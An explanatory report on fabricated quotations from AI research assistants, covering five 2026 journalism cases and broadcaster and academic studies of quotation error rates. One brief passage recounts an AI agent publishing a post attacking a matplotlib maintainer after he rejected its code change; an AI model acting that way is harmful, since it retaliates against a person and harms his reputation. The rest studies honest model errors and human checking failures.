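# Fabricated quotations from AI research assistants and the checking of sources in journalism

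## What a quotation claims and how AI research assistants work

An AI research assistant is a program that people use to find, read, summarise or extract material from sources. It is built on a language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all serve as research assistants, with or without web access. Their answers often contain quotations, some of which are fabricated, meaning that they attribute words in quotation marks to a real person who never said or wrote them. In 2026 several experienced journalists published such quotations.

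### What quotation marks assert

A writer who puts words in quotation marks and names a speaker claims that the speaker said those words on the occasion the article gives or implies. A paraphrase is a weaker claim. "The mayor said the library might have to close" is true if the mayor said anything with roughly that meaning, and readers understand that the reporter chose the wording.

The best-known legal statement of the difference comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, had sued the writer Janet Malcolm and her publishers for libel over passages that quoted him in words absent from more than 40 hours of taped interviews. Malcolm answered that some of their conversations went unrecorded and that she had typed up notes of them. The Court left that dispute to a jury. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that quotation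 marks generally indicate that a passage "reproduces the speaker's words verbatim", which lets readers judge the speaker directly instead of relying on the author's characterisation. He added that a self-condemning quotation can carry more force than criticism from somebody else, because people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless those things are true. Readers who don't know that such a quotation was invented will give it the same weight.

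The context of a quotation matters as well as its words. Reuters' *Standards & Values* requires reporters always to give the context or circumstances of a quotation, and the American broadcaster PBS's *Handle Quotations with Care* forbids producers from placing an answer after a question the speaker was not answering. A genuine quotation therefore comes from a particular recording, document or person, and anyone who can trace it to that source can check the words.

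Standards differ on how exact a quotation must be. Reuters calls quotations "sacrosanct" but accepts that correcting a speaker's grammar may be valid. The Associated Press stylebook rules out even that, according to *Cleaning quotes*, a Canadian discussion of the practice. The US Supreme Court set a looser standard for libel, under which an altered quotation counts as false only if the alteration materially changes the meaning. Practice is looser still. *Journalistic quotation accuracy*, on the linguistics blog Language Log, recalls a comparison of press reports of a 2012 speech by Mitt Romney, in which no two journalists quoted him the same way and none quoted him accurately. A test strict enough to catch every misquotation by an assistant would therefore also catch many by reporters.

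### The ways a quotation can be wrong

Suppose a mayor named Ellen Marsh tells a council meeting on Monday, "I will close the library if the roof fails inspection." At the same meeting, her deputy says, "We should have acted years ago." On Thursday, Marsh tells a radio interviewer, "This budget is a disgrace." A newspaper could misquote her in at least six ways.

| Error | What the newspaper prints | What went wrong |
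|---|---|---|
| Wholly fabricated | "Libraries are a luxury," Marsh said. | She said nothing of the kind. |
| Altered | "I will shut the library if the roof is unsafe," Marsh said. | The sentence is hers, but some of the words are not, and nothing marks the change. |
| Summary in quotation marks | "The library's future depends on its roof," Marsh said. | This is a fair account of her position in words she never used. |
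| Two remarks merged | "This budget is a disgrace, and I will close the library if the roof fails inspection," Marsh said. | She made the two remarks on different days, to different people. |
| Misattributed | "We should have acted years ago," Marsh said. | The deputy said it. |
| Cut so that the meaning changes | "I will close the library," Marsh said. | Every word is hers, but the condition has gone. |

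A summary in quotation marks deserves particular suspicion because it matches the speaker's known views and so sounds right. It is still a fabricated quotation by the definition above. The New York Times printed one in 2026. According to the correction, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced, an AI tool had summarized the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, and presented the summary as a quotation.

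Real cases are rarely as clean as those in the table. In one passage of Malcolm's article, Masson predicts that analysts will call him the greatest analyst after Freud. Nearly all of the passage is missing from the tapes, but its last sentence, "Analysis stands or falls with me now," is there. A checker who searched for only that sentence would have found it and might have trusted the rest. In another passage, a cut changed the meaning. On the tape, Masson recalls an older colleague urging him to keep silent about his dismissal because silence was honourable, because he would save face, and because the archive might take him back in a few years. "Well, he had the wrong man," Masson concludes. The article left out the second and third reasons, so Masson seemed to be rejecting an appeal to honour alone.

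PBS bans merged quotations, which it calls composite sentences, even when the result sounds like something the speaker might have said. Ward's *Quotations*, a guide published by the Online News Association, illustrates cutting with a hypothetical president who says "I will go to war … but only if necessary" and a reporter who prints only the first five words.

These distinctions matter because a given check can find some of these errors and miss others. The simplest check is a verbatim match, which tests whether the quoted words appear, in order, in the source. It catches the invented sentence, the altered one and the summary. It misses the deputy's remark attributed to the mayor, and it misses "I will close the library", because those words do appear in the source. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, makes some of the same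 distinctions, listing fabricated, altered, misattributed and unmarked quotations as separate failures.

### Quotations and citations

A citation points to a document, and a quotation reproduces words from one. A fabricated citation refers to a document that does not exist. For example, the BBC and EBU toolkit records ChatGPT linking to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". A fabricated quotation can appear beside a working link to a real article by a real reporter. This is probably more dangerous, because a reader who clicks the link and sees the right headline may not check further.

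Every quotation from an invented source is false, but a quotation from a real source can be false too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of software that looks for errors in legal documents, scores all quotations from a nonexistent case as false and requires the checker to compare each quotation from a real case with the court's opinion.

Researchers have studied citations far more than quotations. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on systems that tie generated text to evidence, and found that 75 per cent dealt with citing sources and only 13 per cent with quoting them. The systems most often cited a whole document or a paragraph, and cited single sentences in 12 per cent of studies. Much of what we can say about fabricated quotations is therefore inferred from research on citations. This is reasonable because the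 same model writes both, but the error rates may differ. An assistant connected to a search engine could give real links every time and still misquote the sources.

### How an assistant produces an answer

Two of the steps that shape an answer happen before any user types a request. In the first, the developer trains the model to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model fills the gap more or less at random. After training on a very large number of sentences, it gives high probability to "right", "around" or "back". Training makes this change by adjusting a large set of numbers, the model's weights. To answer a request, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. Several continuations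 are usually plausible, and the model chooses among them partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers.

OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of their training texts and do not "copy and paste" from them. This describes the mechanism correctly, but a model can still learn some texts well enough to reproduce them word for word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model, given the start of a famous passage from *The Great Gatsby*, assigned a probability of about 14 per cent to the exact continuation and about 15 per cent to a version one small edit away. The model has something close to the text of a much-reprinted novel, but it is unlikely to have the same for a remark at a county press conference.

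The second step is post-training, which turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. *What is ChatGPT?*, an OpenAI help page from when the product ran on GPT-3.5, describes the classic method, in which people write demonstrations of good answers and compare pairs of outputs, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers now also use automatic graders. After this training, a model asked to "give me three quotations from the minister" will respond with three neatly set out quotations, because that is what a good answer to such a request looks like.

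Without outside material, a model answering a user's request can draw only on its weights and the words of the request. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents or the web and adds the text it finds to the model's context, the stretch of text the model can take into account as it writes. In the research that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 58 per cent of the approaches that use outside evidence fetch it before the model writes. In another 18 per cent, the model writes first and the system then looks for sources to attach, so a link beside a quotation doesn't show that the words came from the linked page. These percentages are shares of published methods, not of commercial products.

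Many current assistants also use tools. The model writes a short command, such as a search query or a web address to open. The surrounding software carries out the command and adds the result to the context. The model may do this many times before it answers. It works with whatever comes back, which may be the full page, the two lines that a search engine displays, a paywall notice or an error message, and it can go on predicting text after any of these.

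### Why a model that has read the page can still misquote it

Even with the right page in its context, an AI research assistant writes a quotation token by token, as it writes everything else, unless the developer has built separate software to copy the text directly. The page strongly influences each prediction. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, point out that copying usually goes well because many of a model's internal components look up earlier text, but the same general predictor still has to produce every word. They added a separate copying component to small research models, which standard models lack.

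Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce passages that were present in the context, including contract clauses and extracts from medical papers. In most errors, the model either replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one or kept writing past the end of the passage. In one small model that they examined closely, the correct next word usually scored far higher than the alternatives, and errors clustered where the gap was small. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), in a review of copying experiments, reports that the best of the leading models in such a test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reproduced contract passages exactly in 56.03 per cent of cases. The passages were long and a single wrong character counted as a failure, so the failure rate in this test should not be taken as the error rate for a one-sentence quotation.

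Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found copying failures in GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro too, both since superseded. They tested the models on strings of two symbols and lists of simulated measurements, which they had deliberately made repetitive. They suggest that a model keeps its place by matching the last few tokens against similar stretches of the source, so it goes to the wrong spot when stretches repeat. Ordinary prose is much less repetitive. A campaign speech built around a refrain might cause a little of the same trouble, but Wen and colleagues did not test one.

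Asking an AI research assistant for exact words does not guarantee an exact quotation. The medical question-answering system in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had a standing instruction to quote every source verbatim, but its quotations still sometimes differed from the text.

### Fabrication and lying

A liar says something he believes is false and intends someone else to believe it. The process described above can produce a false quotation without any such belief or intention. The model generates true and false quotations by the same steps, and they look the same. Some models may sometimes deceive deliberately, but a false quotation alone is poor evidence of that.

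The word "fabricated" is awkward here because in a newsroom it is an accusation. Reuters lists "Do not fabricate or plagiarise" among its ten hallmarks of a journalist, and there the word refers to a person making something up. Applied to an assistant's output, it means that the words are attributed to someone who did not say them. American libel law similarly distinguishes the falsity of a statement from the state of mind of whoever published it. In Masson's case the Court held that a public figure must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and that negligence is not enough. A reporter who trusts an assistant and prints its invented quotation in good faith has not lied, but has still misquoted the person.

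## How invented quotations reached print: five cases from 2026

Between February and May 2026, invented quotations came to light in an American technology site, a European media executive's newsletter, The New York Times, a book about truth and a Norwegian news site. The writers were professionals, and three of them wrote about AI. Most of the evidence on how it happened comes from the writers and their employers, who explained the errors only after someone had caught them and who had reason to play them down.

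### Ars Technica

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. In February he turned down a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. He identified the account as an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to act online with little supervision. A post attacking him then appeared on the account's website. Shambaugh described the episode on his blog. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about it by Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor.

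The story attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that do not appear there. One had him warning that AI agents could "research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduced another, which had him predicting that the boundary between human intent and machine output would "grow harder to trace". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh replied that the quotations "never existed" and that Ars had not contacted him. Because his blog blocks AI agents, he guessed that the authors had asked ChatGPT or something similar to fetch quotations and that it had generated plausible ones when it could not open the page.

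Edwards gave a different account on Bluesky that Sunday. While adding material from Shambaugh's latest post to a draft, he tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract "relevant verbatim source material" for his outline. According to his statement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, the tool would not process the post because its description of harassment triggered content restrictions. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and got a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes* reports his admission that he never checked the quotations in his notes against the blog. He had Covid and was working from bed with a fever and very little sleep.

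If Edwards is right, the block on Shambaugh's blog played no part in the error. ChatGPT had the text of the post, and a paraphrase of it was printed as a quotation. His statement doesn't make clear whether he or ChatGPT added the quotation marks. His account is better evidence than Shambaugh's guess because he was there, but it relies on his memory of an afternoon when he had a high fever.

Critics questioned Edwards's method more than his illness. The blog Pixel Envy asked why a reporter needed a tool for a fairly short blog post, and whether anyone at Ars checks quotations against their sources before publication. Aftermath's *Story about AI being mean gets pulled because journalist used AI* pointed out that the post was a couple of pages of plain English, not 800 pages of legal documents. The point is fair, since copying a few sentences by hand would probably have taken less time than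 using the two tools.

Shambaugh reported the false quotations in a comment under the story, as OSnews recounts, and Ars took the whole story down the same day, according to 404 Media, though TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to Sunday. In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published that Sunday, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the episode "a serious failure of our standards" and wrote that a review of recent work had found no other cases. Edwards took full responsibility and said Orland had no part in the error. Ars had dismissed Edwards by the end of the month, as Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Ars also promised its readers a guide to how it uses AI.

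### Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC for nine years and then ran the Irish division of NRC's owner, the publishing group Mediahuis. In October 2025 he became the group's "Journalism and Society" fellow, a job that included "exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms", according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake*. He wrote a newsletter about threats to journalism, and Mediahuis papers republished some of his posts.

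In early March 2026 a Dutch freelancer, Menno van den Bos, grew suspicious of a post about Journalism 2050, an issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). The post attributed remarks to eight commentators, academics and journalists, and van den Bos could not find the remarks anywhere else. He then checked the rest of Vandermeersch's newsletter. NRC, Vandermeersch's former paper, published the results, which showed "dozens" of false quotations in 15 of 53 posts. Desmarais, in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, reports that some did not appear in the articles and studies Vandermeersch had cited for them, and that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never said the words.

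Vandermeersch (2026), in *I am admitting my mistake*, wrote that he had summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's notebook tool and had written from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. He said he had put words into people's mouths when he "should have presented them as paraphrases". Some of the quotations reflected his own interpretation of what people had said. He said he had often warned colleagues about this mistake, because language models produce "irresistible quotes you are tempted to use as an author".

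One of the people he misquoted was Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia University. He quoted her as saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". When NRC asked whether she had said it, she replied, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot." She answered his explanation in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), writing that the words could not have been paraphrased because they did not exist. She had spent some time looking for anything she might have said on the subject and found nothing.

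Bell objected to more than the quotation marks. If she never made a remark with that meaning, removing them would still have left a false report of her views. Vandermeersch's remedy works only for the quotations that began as real remarks, and he has not said which those were. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) also identified a gap in his account, which leaves two possibilities. Either the tools returned invented direct speech and he failed to check it, or they returned summaries and he turned them into direct speech himself. The second would be a further breach of journalistic standards, however good the summaries were. He declined to comment.

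Vandermeersch left the quotations up until NRC exposed them, although by his own account he had realised months earlier that some were wrong. The Irish Times argued that he had a clear duty to warn the editors who had republished his posts, and who until recently had reported to him as chief executive. Its columnist Fintan O'Toole (The Irish Times, 2026) compared him to a doctor who treats patients by injecting them with a deadly virus. O'Toole also guessed that Vandermeersch, as a former newspaper executive, was looking for ways to cut jobs, but Vandermeersch said he had acted out of enthusiasm.

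Mediahuis suspended him from the fellowship in March. Its AI rules already required every direct quotation to represent the words spoken. In a statement reproduced in *Mediahuis suspends Peter Vandermeersch after former Irish boss admits misuse of AI*, the group said it had removed some of his articles from the Irish Independent's website while it investigated.

### The New York Times and Pierre Poilievre

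On 14 April The New York Times reported that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had secured a majority government. The story quoted Pierre Poilievre on the members of his Conservative Party who had defected to Carney's Liberals. He supposedly said in a March speech that "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left," they should resign that night and run in a by-election the next day. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* records that the quotation also ran in print, on page A7.

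A reader called Iris questioned the quotation within a day. Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the paper's Canada bureau chief, who wrote the story, had posted it on Bluesky, and Iris replied that the words were in none of the March speeches. The Times corrected the story on 1 May, sixteen days later. A spokesperson told Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, that the delay arose because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly.

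The spokesperson also described the request in more detail than is available for most of the other cases. The reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with supposed quotations transcribed from it. One of these was the summary that the paper printed. The reporter could have caught the error by playing the video.

Poilievre gave the real speech in April and, according to Willison's copy of the correction, did not call the defectors turncoats in it. He said constituents should be able to petition to throw out a member who switches parties. That proposal differs from an immediate resignation and by-election, so the invented sentence would have misreported the speech even as a paraphrase.

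The editors wrote that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned". Cyca, writing in the Canadian magazine The Walrus, objected that this made the matter sound like haste. She considers copying quotations from a generative tool a more troubling kind of error than mishearing a speaker. The paper's policy, which she quotes, requires any use of generative AI to "begin with factual information vetted by our journalists". A search for what a politician has said can hardly begin with vetted information. When Cyca asked whether the Times permits AI-generated text in articles as long as someone checks it, the spokesperson declined to answer.

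Cyca also complained about fairness. The Times had cut ties with Alex Preston, a freelance critic whose AI-assisted review reproduced parts of another paper's review, but it announced no penalty for its bureau chief. The cases differ, since Preston's involved plagiarism, but a later email gave some support to Cyca's suspicion that freelancers are punished more harshly for such errors. Although the Poilievre quotation had come from a member of staff, the Times reminded every freelancer that they may not submit AI-generated material. Pugliese reproduces the email in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. The Times called it a periodic reminder.

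### *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effects on what people believe, came out on 12 May. Five days later Ben Mullin, a media reporter at The New York Times, asked him for the source of a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. By the next evening Rosenbaum had acknowledged "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes".

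The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* describes more than half a dozen quotations that were wrong in different ways. The technology journalist Kara Swisher "never said" the long comparison of language models to a mirror that was attributed to her. Two sentences credited to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett are not in it, and she told the paper that they contradict her views on emotion. A remark by Meredith Broussard of New York University was real, but she made it in a radio interview, not in the book Rosenbaum cited. Lee McIntyre, a philosopher of science, recognised only the first half of his quotation. He said that the ideas agreed with his work and that the disputed phrase would have been fine without quotation marks.

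In October, Rosenbaum (2026) reported in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that 26 quotations in the book had not held up. The book has more than 400 citations and had gone through five editorial rounds and over 4,000 tracked changes, in which editors and proofreaders challenged his sources. He had used ChatGPT and Claude to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and had disclosed this in the acknowledgments. He wrote that the early AI errors were easy to catch because they were dead links, false document numbers and quotations with no source. Later, during editing, the AI "fixed" some quotations, and some errors that read cleanly survived.

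That account fits McIntyre's half-real quotation well but Barrett's less well, because polishing a sentence does not usually produce one that its author rejects. It also cannot explain a real remark credited to the wrong book. Some of the 26 probably entered during research. Asking him for sources would not have exposed the Barrett quotations, since he could name a real book.

Rosenbaum knew that ChatGPT invented quotations. Lasica reports in *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room* that Rosenbaum would give it a transcript, ask for five good quotations and get some that were not in the transcript. When the scandal broke, he said that if it served as a warning about AI-assisted research, that was why he had written the book. Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* (2026) called this the wrong lesson, since an author must make sure a book is accurate whatever its sources. If one of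 the misquoted people sued, Rosenbaum and his publisher would be responsible, not OpenAI or Anthropic. Rosenbaum does accept responsibility in his October essay. His publisher, an imprint of BenBella Books, did not respond to the Times. Organisers cancelled some of his events, and he has corrected the Swisher quotation in a new edition after confirming the words with her.

### Nettavisen

The Norwegian case is the smallest of the five, and the only one known to have ended in a formal ruling. In May, an article on new EU rules for single-use plastics on the news site Nettavisen quoted Anja Bakken Riise, the former head of the environmental organisation Framtiden i våre hender ("The Future in Our Hands"), on plastic ketchup sachets. The organisation queried the quotation, and the reporter confirmed that it was an "AI-sammelsurium", roughly an AI hotchpotch. *Norsk tidning fälls för AI-genererat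 citat* (2026), from the Swedish journalists' magazine Journalisten, does not record which tool the reporter used or what the reporter asked it to do.

Nettavisen admitted that its source checking had failed, and pointed out that it had removed the quotation the day it learned of the error. The Norwegian press council, Pressens Faglige Utvalg, ruled against Nettavisen anyway, finding that a quick correction could not outweigh the breach. By that standard, the Times's correction would not have been enough either.

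### What the cases have in common

| Case | Request to the tool | What came back | Source left unchecked | Who noticed | Time to correction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | Verbatim extracts, then an explanation of why the first tool failed | A paraphrase | A short blog post | The man quoted | Same day | Dismissal |
| Vandermeersch | Summaries of reports | Summaries, perhaps with invented quotations | The reports | A freelance journalist | Months after he knew | Suspension |
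| New York Times | A politician's latest remarks | A summary set out as a transcript, with a video link | The video | A reader | 17 days after publication | Correction; no announced penalty |
| Rosenbaum | Research, summaries and editing | Invented, altered and misattributed quotations | Books, articles and interviews | A newspaper reporter | Admitted in 6 days; new edition later | Cancelled events |
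| Nettavisen | Not reported | An invented quotation | Not reported | The speaker's former organisation | Same day it learned | Press council ruling |

In at least three of the cases, the writer worked from an AI summary rather than directly from the source. Rosenbaum also used AI summaries, though he does not attribute particular errors to them. A summary is a reasonable way to find out what a document is about, but it does not show which words are the speaker's own. Once Edwards had pasted a paraphrase into his notes, he could not have told from the notes that it was a paraphrase.

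None of the writers checked the quotations against their sources in time, probably because the quotations looked finished. They had speakers, sources and quotation marks, and they said roughly what the writer expected. Haste could explain the mistakes by Edwards and perhaps Stevis-Gridneff, but Rosenbaum had fifteen months of editing and Vandermeersch was writing his own newsletter. Effort doesn't explain all the cases either, because although checking 400 citations is a large job, searching a two-page blog post for a sentence takes seconds.

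The people who noticed the invented quotations were all outside the editing process. Even NRC, which belongs to the same group as the papers that ran Vandermeersch's posts, had no part in editing them. Shambaugh knew what he had written, and Iris had gone through the March speeches. Editors reading a draft can judge whether a quotation sounds right, but these mostly did. Ars, Mediahuis and the Times already had written rules on AI, which did not prevent the errors.

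Edwards, Vandermeersch and Rosenbaum had all written about the risks of AI, but their cases don't show that knowing about AI gives no protection. An AI reporter who makes this mistake is a better story than a sports reporter who does, so people who write about AI will be overrepresented among the famous cases.

The same problem makes it hard to judge from these cases how common the failure is. Outsiders caught the false quotations because the supposed sources were public or the people quoted were alive and willing to object. Readers would find it much harder to catch an invented line from a private interview, or one that the supposed speaker agrees with. McIntyre thought the ideas in the quotation attributed to him were consistent with his work, and he might never have complained if a reporter had not asked. The public also rarely learns of errors that editors stop before publication, although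 Press Gazette's running list of AI mistakes in journalism includes an editor who pulled three planned columns after noticing warning signs. The only clear proportion in the five cases is 15 posts out of 53, and it comes from one man's newsletter.

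## How often AI assistants get quotations wrong

Measuring an error rate requires collecting a set of answers first and then checking every quotation in them, including the accurate ones that never get reported. Public broadcasters have done something close to this for news. Other researchers have tested related skills, such as naming the person who wrote a given line. Some of their error rates are far higher, largely because the tasks are different.

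### The BBC's first test

In February 2025 the BBC published *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants*, a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. On 5 and 6 December 2024 its researchers asked each assistant 100 news questions, such as "What caused the Valencia floods?", and began every request by asking for BBC News sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks these assistants from its website but lifted the blocks for the test. Forty-five BBC journalists then reviewed 362 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. In many cases the journalists were reviewing answers that cited their own articles.

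The BBC found eight quotations credited to its articles that either differed from the original or did not appear in the cited article. Perplexity, for example, changed "kind, funny and brave soul" to "kind, loving, and brave soul" in a statement from the family of the singer Liam Payne. None of the eight came from ChatGPT. The BBC reported an error rate of 13 per cent, dividing the eight quotations by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotations.

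The foreword describes this as "13% of the quotes", a phrase Owen (2025) repeated in Nieman Lab, a site about journalism. The phrase is slightly wrong, because the figure comes from dividing eight quotations by 62 answers, and an answer can contain several quotations. The share of quotations with errors was therefore at most 13 per cent and probably lower. The report does not give the total number of quotations, so nobody outside the BBC can calculate the exact share.

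The BBC's definition of an error also includes real quotations attributed to the wrong article. For example, Perplexity quoted a police source as saying that the broadcaster Michael Mosley had been dead "for a number of days" when searchers found him. The quotation comes from a different BBC article from the one Perplexity cited.

Eight errors is a small number to build a percentage on. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how much chance could have moved the result. It is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. Treat the result as 8 faulty answers out of 62, so that p = 8/62 = 0.129 and n = 62, and take z = 1.96, the standard value for 95 per cent. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, gives:

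(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = (0.160 ± 0.089) ÷ 1.062

The interval runs from about 7 to 23 per cent, so the test gives a rough estimate of the rate. The interval accounts only for chance, not for disagreement among the journalists, whose ratings matched only moderately in a small check, or for the fact that all four assistants answered the same questions.

### Twenty-two broadcasters

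The BBC repeated the exercise on a much larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The BBC and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports on tests by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 shared questions to the free versions of the same four assistants. Those that normally block assistants lifted their blocks again. In all, 271 journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers, and the main results come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

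This time the journalists rated quotations separately, checking whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. They rated an issue "significant" if it materially affected the accuracy of the quotations, and used "some issues" for lesser faults. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 per cent had significant issues.

| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
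|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 43 (23%) | 134 (71%) | 5 (3%) |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 80 (26%) | 192 (62%) | 6 (2%) |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 65 (25%) | 158 (60%) | 11 (4%) |
| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 103 (36%) | 99 (34%) | 29 (10%) |
| All four | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 291 (28%) | 583 (55%) | 51 (5%) |

ChatGPT got no quotations wrong in the first test, but it did get some wrong in the larger one. The larger sample also narrows the confidence interval for the four assistants' combined error rate, to between about 10 and 14 per cent.

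The BBC and EBU give the 12 per cent figure in their text, but the 40 per cent of answers with at least some issue probably matters more to a newspaper, because a slightly altered sentence is still a misquotation even if it misleads no reader.

Both percentages are shares of answers, so an answer with several bad quotations counts only once. When asked why Birmingham's bin men had gone on strike, Perplexity gave an answer with three bad quotations, two of them under the heading "Key Quotes". It apparently invented one from the Unite union and another from the city council. It also altered a real remark by Unite's general secretary, Sharon Graham, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

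The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* gives examples of all four failures on its list. Gemini called the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", an apparently fabricated phrase that does not appear in the cited source. The European Parliament had said that the EU's membership criteria "are not up for negotiation", and Perplexity changed this to "remain unmet", which turns a statement of principle into a verdict on Turkey. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by his economy minister, although the source it cited had the right name. The toolkit also counts misleading descriptions of a speaker as misattribution, as when Perplexity introduced a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance, only as a "commentator". In another answer, Perplexity left out the quotation marks needed to separate direct quotations from paraphrase.

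The broadcasters did not publish how many of the 128 answers were of each of these kinds, so 12 per cent is not a rate of fabrication. The list also leaves out quotations cut in a way that changes their meaning, so the figure may not include them.

The 13 and 12 per cent figures count different things, in different languages and with different versions of the products, so the drop does not show an improvement. The BBC compared its own results from the two rounds and found that the share of answers with a significant issue of any sort fell from 51 to 37 per cent, but it gave no such comparison for quotations.

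### Tracing real words to their source

A reporter who has a quotation but no source might ask an AI assistant where it came from. In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools on this task. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked every tool to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

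The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, both paid tools, got more articles right than their free counterparts but also got more wrong, mainly because they declined less often.

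The test measured whether the tools could identify the sources of genuine quotations supplied by the researchers, not whether they quoted accurately. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited links that led to error pages, which a reporter could not use to check a source. The test also partly measured whether the tools declined to answer when they should, because some publishers had blocked them and the researchers expected blocked tools to decline. The researchers ran each query once, so a second run might have given different results.

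Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models without search. They showed the models quotations and asked who had written them, using two overlapping benchmarks of 7,964 and 7,656 quotations. GPT-5.1 named the right author 26.7 per cent of the time on one and 22.6 per cent on the other. Several models scored below 10 per cent. Failures included naming nobody as well as naming the wrong person. The models did better with famous authors, and the researchers balanced the benchmarks by fame, race and gender, so the scores do not describe the quotations people look up most. Even with fame held equal, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about ten percentage points more accurate for white men than for the other groups in the first benchmark.

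Another part of the experiment is more useful to journalists. When Berman and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 only for the context of a quotation, it volunteered the right author 13 per cent of the time on the first set. When they added the quotation and its author to the prompt, along with four similar quotations and their authors, it named the right author about 96 per cent of the time. Most of the earlier failures came from missing information rather than from difficulty in matching a name to words on the page. ChatGPT's mistake about Zelensky shows that matching errors still happen.

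Producing a quotation from memory is the reverse task, and the evidence on it is old. *QUILL* (2024) tested how well models supply famous quotations. More than half of those from Llama 2 13B, a small model even at the time, were not genuine.

### Tests of newer models

The broadcasters tested products running on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. No test from the second half of 2026 appears to isolate quotations from people in the news, and a chatbot could do well on the following two tests and still misquote people. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact questioned chatbots daily for ten weeks and scored their answers to 22 questions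 on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

The closest thing to a current measurement comes from medicine. *Verifiable by Construction*, published in September 2026, gave 14 models the relevant sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, asked each model 222 questions, and required a verbatim quotation for every clinical claim. Software then looked for each quotation in the section the model had cited, ignoring small formatting differences and allowing cuts marked with an ellipsis.

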